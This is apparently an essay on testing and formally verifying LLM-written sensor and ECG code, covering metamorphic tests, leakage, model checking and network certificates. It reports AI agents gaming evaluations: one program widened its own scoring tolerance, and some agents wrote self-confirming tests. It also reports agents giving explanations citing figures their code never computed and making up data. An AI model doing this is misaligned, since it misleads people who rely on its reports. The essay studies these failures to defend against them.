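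Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones tend to be harder to notice. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026), which tested programs for quantum physics, found that weaker models mostly fail to write code that runs. As models improve, the main difficulty becomes getting the science right. Returning error messages to the model helped mainly in the first five rounds, and helped less with scientific mistakes. In *SWE-bench Science* (2026), where coding agents repaired scientific software, the agent with the fewest scientific errors used Claude Opus 5 and still made 58 on 119 tasks. In 24 of these, the repair relied on a wrong or incomplete scientific idea, such as a wrong mathematical definition.

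An older study, *SensorBench* (Quan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), compared four models with three people on the same signal-processing tasks, using the same Python libraries. The people were a researcher with a doctorate, a doctoral student and an undergraduate, who each beat all four models on 64%, 56% and 52% of the tasks, respectively. The people did much better on some tasks, including calculating heart rate from an ECG. But they spent 7 to 12 hours on the work, and the best model tested, GPT-4o, is now far behind current ones.

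Quan and colleagues also found that writing code with ready-made libraries gave each model its best result on 56 to 68% of tasks, compared with 12 to 24% for answering in text. Of the four prompting strategies they tested, having the model check its own solution worked best on 48% of tasks, more than any other strategy.

Errors can also go unnoticed when a program runs on a small device. In *Autopilots Need Parachutes*, Morabito and Wu (2026) had language models prepare sensor data, convert a trained neural network to a compact format and write the code to run it on a device. On a microcontroller, a chip with very little memory, GPT-4o completed all three stages in 9 of 30 runs. Morabito and Wu conclude that the main difficulty is managing silent failures rather than writing code. In a silent failure, the code looks correct but doesn't work properly on the device.

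They also measured how closely the working programs resembled versions written by experts. Most scored around 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 is the closest match, but some differed noticeably from the expert version and still produced valid output. Resemblance is a poor substitute for testing, because two heart-rate programs that differ only in whether they contain 200 or 360 are almost identical as text, yet one gives the wrong heart rate for every patient.

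### Faults in the code and faults in the method

A program can fail because the code doesn't carry out the intended method, or because the method doesn't suit the question. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (June 2026) provides some evidence about which is more common. Two open models answered multiple-choice questions about series of numbers, such as whether two series rise and fall together. Each model was tested in three setups, which were direct inference, a coding agent with only Python, and a hybrid with both Python and the numbers. One of the models, Qwen, has results for only one of the two benchmarks because its reasoning on the other grew too long.

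| Benchmark and model | Direct inference | Coding agent | Hybrid | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSeriesExam, gpt-oss-120b | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% | 40.1% |
| TimeSeriesExam, Qwen3-Next-80B | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% | 40.1% |
| TSFU, gpt-oss-120b | 55.6% | 63.0% | 65.6% | 29.3% |

The hybrid did best every time. Compared with direct inference, code alone improved gpt-oss's results but worsened Qwen's. Part of gpt-oss's improvement may come from a limit on how long the model could reason, which cut off 27% of its direct answers on TimeSeriesExam but only 4% of its answers as a coding agent.

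The researchers then had a language model examine every answer for faults.

| Fault | Direct inference | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coding mistake that affects the result | not applicable | 4% |
| Unsuitable overall strategy | 33% | 10% |
| Suitable strategy, wrong method or threshold | 7% | 24% |
| Misunderstanding of a key concept | 40% | 32% |
| Misreading of the results | 40% | 33% |
| Unsupported assumption about the data | 40% | 35% |

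One answer, even a correct one, can have several faults, so the percentages have no meaningful total. But the coding agents went wrong far more often in choosing a method or interpreting its output than in writing the code.

In one example, an agent had to describe how the period of a square wave changes. Its code looked for points where the value changed sign and found none in the second half, so the agent concluded that the wave had stopped there and missed a change in the pattern. The same method would fail on data from a phone in a walker's pocket. Gravity keeps the vertical acceleration around 9.8 m/s², so it may never cross zero during an ordinary walk, and a program that counts sign changes would find no steps.

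The 4% is probably too low. The judge was gpt-oss itself, which read the code but didn't test it. Its verdicts matched human labels 90% of the time, but on only 36 examples, which the researchers had also used to choose the judge. The two people who labelled those examples agreed only moderately with each other.

*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested generated code directly, using 25 questions about fitness-tracker data, each with a precise analysis plan. Seven data scientists turned each plan into a description of a Python function, wrote their own version of the function, and wrote unit tests, which call a function with a chosen input and compare the result with the known correct one. The agent's code passed 75.5% of the 173 tests on the first attempt, and code from the underlying model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, passed 58.4%.

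The description specified exactly what to compute, so vague requests can't explain these failures. Many of the tests covered awkward cases, such as a user with only a few days of data. Mistakes in handling data were the most common fault, at 11.0%, while mistakes in logic or calculation accounted for 3.9%. Much of this code might have given the right answer on ordinary data, which could help explain why the judge in the other study saw so few coding mistakes.

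When the code crashed, the agent received the error message and could try again, up to five times. This raised the pass rate only to 79.0%. The data scientists spent 75 hours on their work, or about 26 minutes per test, so good unit tests take considerable human work even when generating the code takes almost none.

### Reasons that no code ever computed

A coding agent can also answer without using any output from its code. In the June 2026 study, agents that could see the data only through Python did this in about 6% of their answers. Those answers were right 42% of the time, compared with 64% overall. One agent kept getting syntax errors and finally assumed that two series were positively correlated.

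Wu, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *BALMS*, found more of this in predictions of mental wellbeing. One of their agents, PHIA, used Python to predict a person's stress on a scale of 1 to 5 from two weeks of fitness-tracker data. They followed ten of its predictions step by step, with Qwen2.5-14B as the language model. In eight, the agent ran out of steps and then gave an answer with a fluent explanation that cited changes or thresholds it had never computed.

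For one participant, the agent wrote four pieces of code to compare the day with the previous week. Each piece stopped before printing anything, and each time the system reported that the code had run with no output. When required to answer, the agent predicted a stress level of 4. It said that steps and active minutes had fallen significantly and that sleep was notably less efficient than usual, but none of its code had produced these comparisons.

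PHIA's score on this dataset gave little sign of the problem. Its average error was 0.57 points, close to the 0.48 from always predicting the average. The error was low because PHIA answered 3 for 77% of the days, and 3 is near the average. On another dataset, where it predicted anxiety on a scale of 0 to 3, it answered 2 for 86% of the days. Most people in that dataset reported much less anxiety, and PHIA's error was 1.52, compared with 0.80 from always predicting the average. Comparing a program's error with that of a constant answer is therefore one of the easiest useful tests, and it doesn't require access to the code.

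A second language model, acting as judge, did not notice either. It rated PHIA's explanations on the anxiety data 4.28 out of 5, close to the highest score in that comparison. The judge saw the sensor data and the explanation, but no record of what the code had returned. Someone with that record could search it for each number or comparison in the explanation.

There are only ten traces, all from a small and fairly old model. Wu and colleagues saw the same patterns in two other small models. Stronger agents can also accept empty results. *PRBench* (2026), which had agents reproduce physics papers, reports that agents almost never trace a suspicious result back to its cause if the code raised no error. In one case, OpenAI's Codex wrote scripts that ran to the end but produced no output. Agents typically accepted such results or, at worst, made up data.

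A standing program can't give a reason made up after the fact, because its answer comes only from its code. It can still return a default answer, such as "normal" when it finds no heartbeats, so a tester should run it on a flat-line recording.

### Tracing one wrong number

Whether testing reveals a wrong sampling rate depends heavily on the choice of test. Suppose two R-peaks are 288 readings apart in a Boston recording, which has 360 readings a second. The interval is 288/360 = 0.8 seconds, or 75 beats a minute. A program that assumes 200 readings a second gets 288/200 = 1.44 seconds, or 41.7 beats a minute, and flags a normal heart rate as slow.

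The error multiplies every heart rate by 200/360, so the program flags anyone whose true rate is below 108 beats a minute. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the program assumes 360 readings a second but the device takes 200, a true rate of 45 comes out as 81, and the program flags only patients whose true rate is below 33.

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes the same kind of error in physics simulations as "silent drift". An unverified number enters at an early stage and passes through all the later ones because nothing in the process makes anyone look at it again.

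Only some tests reveal the fixed value of 200, even with the right recording at hand.

| Test | Result | Reveals the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program | It finishes normally | No |
| Check that the rate is humanly possible | 41.7 is possible | No |
| Compare the positions of the R-peaks with the labels | The positions match | No |
| Compare the heart rate with the labels | 41.7 instead of 75 | Yes |
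| Make an artificial signal with a spike every 0.8 seconds, at 360 readings a second | 41.7 instead of 75 | Yes |
| Keep every second reading and tell the program that the rate is now 180 | 83.3, although the heart has not changed | Yes |

The third row applies when only the final conversion uses the wrong sampling rate. If the program also uses that rate to set its filters, some peaks may move or disappear. When only the conversion is wrong, the peak detector can score perfectly while the program reports the wrong heart rate every time, so the tester has to score the quantity that someone will act on.

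The artificial signal works only if the tester chooses its sampling rate independently. If a language model uses the wrong rate of 200 readings per second in both the program and the test, it may write a test with a spike every 160 readings and expect 75 beats a minute. The faulty program passes because 160 readings at that rate take 0.8 seconds, which is 75 beats a minute. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 wrong programs from coding agents and found that some of the agents' own checks relied on the same wrong assumption as the code. Others covered too few cases or accepted almost any reasonable-looking result. The study recommends numerical checks from a source outside the agent. For the heart-rate program, that source can be the recording's header file.

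### What a labelled recording can establish

Running a program on a labelled recording shows how often its output matches the labels. Any claim about how it would do on similar cases is an inference, and its strength depends on how many independent cases the tester has.

The Boston collection has about 109,000 labelled beats, but they come from 47 people. Beats from the same person look alike, so the effective sample size for judging whether a program will work on a new patient is closer to 47. If a program worked on all 47 people, and they were a random sample of future patients, the tester could claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 6% of patients, since 0.94^47 is roughly 0.05. Treating the 109,000 beats as independent would put the failure rate below 0.003%, which is not a credible figure for new patients.

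An average can also hide a complete failure on one recording. Recording 114 has its signals swapped, so a program might find nothing useful in the first channel. If it worked perfectly on the other 47 recordings and each recording counted equally, its average accuracy would still be about 98%. The sample request for AutoIOT sensibly asks for the accuracy of each recording separately.

Running a program on a recording can reveal errors only under the conditions the recording contains. If no window has a heart rate below 60, a bradycardia program that never raises a flag will pass. A recording also cannot cover changes that come after the test, such as a new device.

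#### Widening the target

Even a good recording can't reliably test a program that controls its own scoring. One of AutoIOT's heartbeat programs raised its accuracy score by widening the tolerance for counting a detected R-peak as correct.

It's easy to calculate how much this can help. At 75 beats a minute, labelled peaks are 0.8 seconds apart. A tolerance of 0.05 seconds on either side covers 0.1 of every 0.8 seconds, so a detection at a random moment has a 12.5% chance of counting as correct. At 0.15 seconds the chance is 37.5%, and at 0.4 seconds it is 100%. (These tolerances are illustrations, as Shen and colleagues don't report the ones their programs used.)

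Another program might always mark a smaller bump 0.3 seconds after the true peak. It would score zero with a tolerance of 0.15 seconds and perfectly with a tolerance of 0.3 seconds. The heart rate it computes would be correct in both cases, because every mark is late by the same amount. The right tolerance therefore depends on what the program is for, since a constant delay doesn't affect heart rate but does matter when examining the shape of each beat.

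Shen and colleagues found the change by reading the programs to learn why they had done better than some published detectors. The score alone would not have revealed it, since accuracy can rise when either the detector or the scoring changes. Having code to read is a real advantage here, but a tester could have avoided the problem by keeping the scoring in a separate file that the model can't edit and running every version through it. Reporting false detections alongside missed beats would also have helped, because a program that marks too many peaks then loses points for the extra ones.

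### Choosing the winner on the test data

AutoIOT picks the best of five program versions by their results on the user's data, so the chosen version's score on that data is too high on average, even if nobody has tampered with the scoring.

Suppose all five versions have a true accuracy of 80%, and the tester tries each on 200 cases. Chance alone makes the scores vary, with a standard deviation of

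√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. If the versions make their errors independently, the highest of five such scores is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the true value. The winner therefore shows about 80 + 1.16 × 2.8 ≈ 83%, though it is no better than the others.

Real versions of one program probably share many errors, which reduces the effect. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the winner gains about 1.6 points instead of 3.3. Testing on more cases also reduces the gain, to about a third of a point with 20,000 independent cases.

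Selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rise from 0.85 to 0.97 in Shen and colleagues' heartbeat example. But AutoIOT also shows the model its results on the same data after each round, so later versions can adapt to peculiarities of those recordings. Shen and colleagues averaged ten runs, which makes the figure steadier but doesn't remove the bias if each run chooses its best program using the same recordings.

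The remedy is to set some recordings aside before the model starts work. The model can use the others any number of times. After it chooses a final version of the program, the tester runs that version once on the reserved recordings. If the result is poor and the model tries again, those recordings no longer count as unseen data.

#### The same person on both sides

The recordings set aside for testing should also come from different people from the rest. Suppose a researcher has 50 windows from each of 30 volunteers, shuffles all 1,500 and sets a fifth aside for testing. Almost certainly, every volunteer will have windows in both groups. This can cause a problem called leakage, in which a neural network learns how each volunteer walks and jogs, recognises the volunteer in the test windows, and scores well without learning what walking looks like in general.

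Shuffling windows into training and test sets is a bigger problem when the windows overlap. If each ten-second window starts five seconds after the previous one, neighbouring windows share half their readings, and shuffling often puts one in each set.

Scores can fall sharply on people who were not in the training data, as one trained classifier's did in Ji and colleagues' stair-climbing test. To measure performance on new people, the researcher has to divide the volunteers into training and test groups before dividing the windows. Dividing by recording is not always enough, because the same person can appear in more than one. The Boston collection, for example, has 48 recordings from 47 people.

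Leakage mainly affects learned components, but it can also occur in ordinary code. If a language model tries several thresholds for detecting R-peaks and keeps the one that works best on a patient's recording, that patient has become part of the training data, even though the finished program contains only the chosen threshold.

### Tests that need no labels

Labels are expensive, and most sensor data has none. A tester can still change a recording in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, and check whether the program's answer shows that effect. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Four such changes are useful for the heart-rate program.

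One test is to convert the recording from millivolts to microvolts, multiplying every voltage by 1,000, and give the program the new unit. The heart rate should not change, because the heartbeats are still at the same moments. A program that treats anything above 0.5 as a peak, a threshold meant for millivolts, will now count tiny bumps as heartbeats.

In the **resampling test**, the tester keeps every second reading and halves the sampling rate given to the program. The heart rate should stay the same apart from rounding. At 75 beats a minute and 180 readings a second, rounding the time between beats by one reading changes the result by about half a beat per minute. A larger change suggests that the program uses a fixed sampling rate somewhere. If the program doesn't accept a sampling rate as input, the tester can identify the problem without running it.

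The **time-shift test** starts the window a little later. This should hardly matter for a steady heartbeat, but it does for a program that counts the peaks in five seconds and multiplies by 12. At a true rate of 58 beats a minute, a five-second window contains four or five peaks, depending on where it starts, so the program reports 48 or 60 and flags the patient only at 48. A program that measures the intervals between peaks reports 58 both times.

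The tester can also add noise of a stated size to a recording and compare the program's flags with and without it. For the Boston recordings, a 30-hertz hum is a better test than random noise because the double-speed tapes contain one. The flag may change for good reason in windows where the heart rate is close to 60 beats per minute, so the tester should decide beforehand which windows must keep the same flag.

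The same approach works where nobody can write a formula. If a person walks steadily for a minute and the program's answer switches from walking to jogging when the window starts half a second later, one of the two answers must be wrong. To detect this error, a tester needs to know only that the activity didn't change, not which activity it was.

A program that always answers "normal" passes all four tests, so the tester also needs to change the recording in ways that should change the answer. For example, keeping every second reading without changing the stated sampling rate makes the heart appear to beat twice as fast, so the reported rate should double. An agent that answers 3 almost regardless of the data, as PHIA did, would fail such a test.

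Some errors pass tests that don't use labels. For example, a program that misses every second heartbeat would report 37.5 beats a minute when the true rate is 75. It would give the same answer when the units or the sampling rate change, and correctly double it when the recording plays twice as fast. Only a comparison with a known heart rate, from a labelled recording or an artificial signal, would reveal the error, so tests without labels can reduce the need for labels but not eliminate it.

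A tester can also check the tests themselves. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* proposes judging agents' tests by whether they accept valid programs and detect deliberately introduced errors. In the heart-rate program, the tester could replace 360 with 200, remove the step that merges double detections, or skip every second peak. If the tests still pass after one of these changes, they need another case.

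### Why a fixed program is cheap to test

All of these tests need many runs. The Boston recordings last 24 hours in total, so testing 100 noisy copies of each means processing 2,400 hours of ECG, and the tester may want to repeat this at several noise levels.

Once the program is written, running it on the tester's own computer takes only computing time. With direct inference, the tester pays for the model to process every reading on every run. Patherya and colleagues calculated a price of over $430 for one patient's day of ECG, so the 100 copies would cost more than $43,000, even if the readings fitted into the model's prompt.

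A fixed program with no random steps gives the same answer for the same readings, provided the software libraries stay the same. So if the answer changes after the tester adds noise, the noise caused it. When the language model gives the answer directly, the tester first has to rule out ordinary variation between repeated runs.

A hospital can also save the tests and rerun them whenever someone edits the program or updates a library. Any difference from the earlier results needs an explanation. With a coding agent, the tester would have to run the tests on every new program, which works only if each program accepts the same inputs and returns the same kind of answer.

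Some checks can keep running on every decision after testing ends. RADAR, a system built by Yan and colleagues, checks an agent's operations against facts already recorded about the data. For example, if a complete list of a column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States" instead of letting it return an empty table. On the 1,054 tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors and DS-STAR made 405, though part of the improvement came from a better search for relevant files.

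RADAR was much better at preventing wrong transformations, such as faulty joins between tables, than errors in selecting the data. Wrong transformations fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of the delivered results, while selection errors fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A heart monitor could use a similar check to compare the program's sampling rate with the rate in the header file and refuse to run the program if they differ. Reading the wrong channel of recording 114 is a selection error, and a check would catch it only if someone had noted which signal each channel really contains.

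## Proving properties of the program

A monitor will receive readings that were not in the test recordings, no matter how many recordings a tester tries. A proof can cover those readings too, because it is based on the text of the program. For example, the bradycardia program calculates heart rate as 60 × *f/n*, which always falls when *n* rises and *f* stays the same, so a longer gap between beats can never make it report a faster heart rate.

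Such a proof always shows that the output has some property if the inputs satisfy some assumption, and somebody has to choose both the property and the assumption.

### A small alarm rule

Consider a monitor that receives one heart rate a second and sounds an alarm after three slow ones in a row. For each new rate, the program does the following:

1. If the rate is below 60, add one to a counter, which stops at 3.
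2. Otherwise, set the counter back to 0.
3. Sound the alarm if the counter is 3.

The specification is that whenever the alarm sounds, the last three rates were all below 60.

A verification tool needs no recording for this. It lets each rate take any value its data type allows and reasons about all the values together. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC+*, point out that a single query can cover all 65,536 values of a 16-bit number.

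SonarQube used **static analysis** to look for suspicious patterns in AutoIOT's programs. Abstract interpretation, a stricter form, works out which values each variable can have. The counter starts at 0. It lies between 0 and 1 after one rate, between 0 and 2 after two, and between 0 and 3 after three, and then the range stops growing. This proves that the counter never exceeds 3, however long the monitor runs.

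The ranges can't prove the specification because they don't show how the counter relates to earlier rates. They can also cause false warnings. In a five-second window of 1,800 readings, two neighbouring peaks can each be almost anywhere. An analyser that tracks only ranges doesn't record that the second peak comes after the first, so it concludes that the distance between them could be zero and warns of a division by zero. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) acknowledges that the method can make "stupid mistakes" of this kind, though it works well in practice.

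**Bounded model checking** uses a solver to check whether any combination of inputs can make the program break its specification within a fixed number of rounds. Suppose the programmer forgot step 2, so the counter never goes back to 0. The rates 50, 80, 50 and 50 then set off the alarm, although the last three were not all slow. A check of three rounds finds no error, but a check of four returns a sequence like this one. If a check of 100 rounds finds no error, the program meets its specification for every possible sequence of 100 rates, but it could still fail at the 101st.

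**K-induction** removes that limit. The tool first checks that the specification holds for the first *k* rounds. It then checks that, starting from any state, if the specification holds for *k* rounds in a row, it also holds in the next. If both checks succeed, the specification holds in every round.

With *k* = 1, the second check fails on the alarm rule. The tool may start with the counter at 2 and earlier rates of 80 and 80, so one more slow rate sounds the alarm wrongly. The real program can never reach that state, but the check doesn't rule it out. With *k* = 2, the tool finds a similar unreachable starting state with the counter at 1. With *k* = 3, all three rates fall inside the rounds the tool examines. Any rate of 60 or more among them would have reset the counter, so the alarm can sound only if all three were slow, and the proof is complete.

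A program that never sounds the alarm also satisfies this specification. Someone has to add the reverse requirement, that three slow rates in a row always set off the alarm.

### How far a misplaced peak can move the answer

The same kind of reasoning gives a robustness guarantee for the version of the bradycardia program that averages the intervals between eleven neighbouring R-peaks. This version flags the window if the average exceeds 1,000 milliseconds, which is equivalent to 60 beats a minute. The guarantee assumes that the program finds every peak and places each one within 5 milliseconds of its true time, or just under two readings at 360 readings a second.

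Call the true times *t*₀ to *t*₁₀ and the errors *e*₀ to *e*₁₀. Each of the nine peaks in the middle ends one interval and begins the next, so its error cancels out. The measured average is

(*t*₁₀ − *t*₀)/10 + (*e*₁₀ − *e*₀)/10

The first part is the true average. The second is at most (5 + 5)/10 = 1 millisecond in either direction. If the true average is below 999 milliseconds, the program cannot raise a flag, and if it is above 1,001, the program must raise one. In beats per minute, the decision is certain unless the true rate lies between

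60,000/1,001 ≈ 59.94 and 60,000/999 ≈ 60.06

Before adding noise to recordings, a tester has to decide which windows must keep the same flag. This calculation identifies those windows when the noise only shifts the peaks.

An automatic tool may reach a weaker conclusion than the hand calculation, though still a correct one. If it treats the ten intervals as unrelated, it allows an error of 10 milliseconds in each one and also in their average, so the uncertain range grows to between 59.4 and 60.6.

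The proof also assumes that the sampling rate is right. A device clock that is off by 0.1% shifts the average by another millisecond, as much as all the peak errors combined. If someone enters 200 readings a second as the assumed rate, the proof still succeeds, but it is useless for a Boston recording, which has a different rate.

#### One missed heartbeat

Now suppose the heart beats 64 times a minute and the program misses a peak in the middle. The eleven true peaks are 937.5 milliseconds apart and span 9,375 milliseconds. The program detects only ten peaks, which make nine intervals over the same span. These average about 1,042 milliseconds, so the program reports 57.6 beats a minute and raises a false alarm.

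The same would happen at any true rate from 60 up to about 66.7. An extra peak in the middle has the opposite effect and hides true rates between about 54.5 and 60. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply here because it assumed that the program finds every peak. Under that assumption, the doubtful range was only 0.12 beats a minute wide. With one missed beat, it is more than fifty times as wide.

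A proof that the detector finds every beat would itself rest on assumptions about the signal. If every R-peak rises above 0.8 millivolts and the noise stays below 0.2 millivolts, a detector with a threshold of 0.6 millivolts will not miss a beat. But whether a patient's R-peaks are that tall depends on the patient and the electrodes, so it can't be proved from the program alone. The program can partly check for missed beats while running, for example by returning no answer when one interval is about twice as long as its neighbours. A heart that really skips a beat produces the same gap, so a person should review these cases.

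### Industrial controllers

The sensor programs best suited to proof run on programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that operate pumps, burners and emergency stops. According to *ESBMC-PLC+*, a controller repeats a short cycle, typically every 1 to 100 milliseconds. It copies all the sensor values, runs its program once on that copy, and sets its outputs. Most of the state is true-or-false values, timers and counters. PLCverif, a verification tool used at the research centre CERN since 2019, has found safety violations there that manual review had missed.

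Engineers write many of these programs as ladder diagrams, drawings that resemble relay circuits. *ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) translates the diagrams into a form that ESBMC, a general model checker, can process.

One example is a stairwell light program that comes with a commercial controller board. An engineer might specify that the light is on only when the motion sensor or the manual switch is active. ESBMC-PLC found a counterexample two cycles long, but the specification was wrong, because a timer is meant to keep the light on for 20 seconds after someone passes. The tool also warned that two instructions for the manual switch can act in the same cycle. When someone presses the button, the first turns the switch on and the second immediately turns it off, so the button can never turn on the light, a fault that is not visible in the drawing.

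Dantas and colleagues tested the tool on 241 program variants with known answers.

| Outcome | Variants |
|---|---|
| Proved safe for any number of cycles | 127 |
| Violation found | 90 |
| Safe only if a number never overflows, which it can | 7 |
| Refused, because the program uses unsupported features | 17 |

None of the verdicts was wrong by the current labels, and a typical run took about 0.03 seconds. The researchers had corrected one label after an earlier run disagreed with it, though a second method supports the correction. They also wrote 217 of the 241 variants themselves. Only 13 of the 127 proofs involve a timer or a counter, and the rest concern true-or-false logic, which is simpler than anything in the bradycardia program. The supported ladder diagrams do arithmetic only on whole numbers.

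#### Checking the translation

As with *TrustedCode*, the proof covers only the translation, which may differ from the original program. To address this, Dantas and colleagues prove on paper that one round of the translated loop matches one cycle of the diagram, under eight stated assumptions. For each program, they also use a solver to compare the translation with C code that an independent compiler, MATIEC, generates from the same file. The solver searches for any input and starting state that make the two differ after one cycle. They then deliberately flip one output and repeat the comparison to check that it can detect a difference.

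The two versions matched for 210 of 229 variants. Thirteen differed, all because the translator ignores a signal that switches custom blocks off. The researchers also collected 413 programs from GitHub. The tool accepted only 115 of them, and the two versions matched for all 104 that the comparison could handle. PLCverif, which uses a different proof engine, gave the same verdicts on all 207 variants it could run. These checks could still miss a mistake that MATIEC and the translator share, or one that appears only over several cycles.

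ESBMC can also read MATIEC's C code directly, but it then proved only 2 of the 127 safe programs. The compiler gives each variable a hidden flag that lets someone force its value. No program sets the flag, but the induction starts from any state, including states where it is set. When the researchers added the fact that the flag is never set, and a similar fact for counters, ESBMC proved 117 of the remaining 125. A proof may therefore fail because of the code's bookkeeping even when the program is safe.

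#### Properties that depend on history

ESBMC's induction is stricter than the textbook version. Since a change that fixed a wrong verdict, it can prove a property only if no single cycle can break it from any starting state. The alarm rule fails this test for every *k*, because one cycle from the false starting state with the counter at 2 breaks the specification.

Dantas and colleagues measured the gap with two families of programs. In the first, two identical channels pass a signal through *n* stages, and their outputs should always agree. In the second, two counters count the same pulses and should reach their limit together. The tool found every bug the researchers planted but proved none of the correct versions. PLCverif proved them all in at most 16 seconds by computing which states the program can reach.

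Textbook k-induction would prove the first family with *k* = *n*, but it can't prove the second for any *k*, because any number of cycles can pass before the pulse that reveals that the two counters are unequal. Someone has to supply an extra fact, called an invariant, that the two counts are always equal.

### Recovering a controller from its recordings

Some plants have lost the source code of their controllers but still have years of recorded inputs and outputs. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) had Claude reconstruct the code from such recordings. The model received a summary of 4,000 cycles, less than seven minutes of operation, and wrote a program. Software then ran that program on the recorded inputs and reported where its outputs differed from the recorded ones. This check was done up to three times.

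Of 47 programs, 43 reproduced their recording exactly. On new random inputs, the outputs matched in 94% of cycles on average, and 25 of 45 programs matched perfectly. Chang and Khan also designed inputs to trigger rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault, and agreement dropped to 83%. For one pulse generator, it fell from 100% to 13%. In another case, the recording showed only the minimum length of a delay, so the model assumed 1 second when the true value was 1.5.

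Most of the errors were in branches that the recording had never exercised. Adding one recording of rare behaviour for 31 of the programs raised agreement on further inputs of that kind from 80% to 98%. More evidence did not help every method. A classical learning algorithm without a language model matched 97% of the original recording but only 40% of new inputs. After it received the extra recording, it matched 44% of the rare behaviour.

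These checks are all tests. Thirty of the programs came with 275 written safety and behaviour rules, and the recovered versions satisfied 271 of them after the second recording, but again only on the inputs that the researchers replayed. A model checker could try to prove those rules for all inputs. It could not prove that a recovered program matches the lost one, because only the recording remains to compare it with.

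### When a language model writes the proof too

Programmers can make ordinary code provable by adding contracts. A precondition states what must be true before a function runs, such as that *f* and *n* are positive. A postcondition states what must be true afterwards, such as that the result equals 60 × *f/n*. Loops also need invariants, which are facts that remain true on every pass. A tool then turns the code and its contracts into logical statements and tries to prove them.

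*AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write C programs together with such contracts. The system generates several versions, asks the model to combine and alter the better ones, and stops when the proof tool Frama-C accepts one. On a small set of 68 tasks, Frama-C accepted a program in up to 90% of cases. The rate still reached 88% when the request described only what the program should do, without the contracts.

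The model wrote the contracts, and the search rewards only acceptance. A heart-rate function whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative can return zero for every patient and still pass.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such acceptance tells us about a program. The study used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover. On one set of simple tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of these, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved things like termination but nothing about the result. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the specification. This last measure can miss useful postconditions, since they don't have to refer to such a definition, but that doesn't affect the 94.7% figure.

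In one system, every program has a postcondition tied to the specification. Even so, 11% of the verified programs on one set of tasks and 15% on another failed hidden tests, most likely because the specification didn't capture the request. Similarly, a controller that passes all its checks can still fail its task.

How well models do depends heavily on how much of the specification, code and proof they are given. In DafnyBench, the specification and code are given, and the model restores missing hints for the prover. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, reports that the best model solved about 89% of these tasks. *VeriContest* (2026) contains 1,006 programming-contest problems that require the model to write a specification, code and a proof from a plain-language description. On 687 of these problems, GPT-5.5 succeeded end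 to end 5.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 1.9%. Vempaty and colleagues reached 7.8% with a system of seven agents, but that system could repair its attempts, so its result isn't directly comparable with the other two.

If an exact specification exists, a language model may not be the best tool for writing the program. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compares GPT-5 with ltlsynt, a program that constructs controllers by logic alone, on 433 formal specifications of controllers. GPT-5, with one attempt at each, solved at most 229. Ltlsynt produced solutions for 396, usually within seconds. Its method guarantees they are correct, and a separate check confirmed 354 before time ran out on the others.

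None of these tests involved raw sensor signals. According to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), earlier benchmarks for verified Dafny code consist of textbook tasks that average about 19 lines.

### What blocks proof in a typical Python program

A program like AutoIOT's heartbeat detector is much harder to prove than a ladder diagram. One reason, though a lesser one for most sensor programs, is that a proof tool has to infer the types that Python leaves undeclared. According to the survey *ESBMC* (2026), the Python version of that checker rejects paths where the type stays ambiguous, or treats them more broadly than necessary.

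**Decimal arithmetic** on a computer is inexact. At 10 readings a second, a program that times a one-second gap by adding 0.1 ten times gets 0.9999999999999999. If the rule is to flag gaps of at least one second, the program misses this one. The robustness proof above used exact numbers, so strictly speaking it doesn't cover a program that rounds them.

Rounding is easy to avoid in the last step of the bradycardia program. At 360 readings a second, the average of ten intervals exceeds one second exactly when the first and last peaks are more than 3,600 readings apart. The program can compare these whole numbers instead, and a model checker can easily handle the comparison. The earlier filters can't avoid rounding this way. Many of them feed each output back into the next calculation, so a proof has to show that the rounding errors stay small however long the recording is.

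A call to a library function, such as a filter or `find_peaks()`, is one line of Python, but it runs long functions, some of them written in other programming languages. In practice, someone has to write a contract for each library function and assume that it holds. For `find_peaks()`, a contract can safely say that every position returned is a local high point, but this doesn't help to show that the heart rate is right. It would help to assume that every position is a heartbeat, but that is false. A small set of fixed operators, such as Flash-Fusion's, would at least let engineers write each contract once and use it in every plan.

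**Learned components** have no contract that anyone could write, since no formula defines walking. It is still possible to prove something about them.

### Certificates for neural networks

A robustness certificate is a proof that a network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given one. For an activity recogniser, it might show that a particular window is still classified as "walking" when any or all of its 600 readings change by up to 0.05 metres per second squared.

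The simplest way to obtain one is to push ranges through the network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, show how this loses precision. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let one layer compute

*y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂

Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the range method gives the sum a range of −4 to 4. But *x*₂ cancels out, so the sum is 2*x*₁, which stays between −2 and 2. This is the same error as treating the ten intervals between heartbeats as unrelated, and it grows with every layer. Better methods express each bound in terms of the original inputs, which preserves such cancellations.

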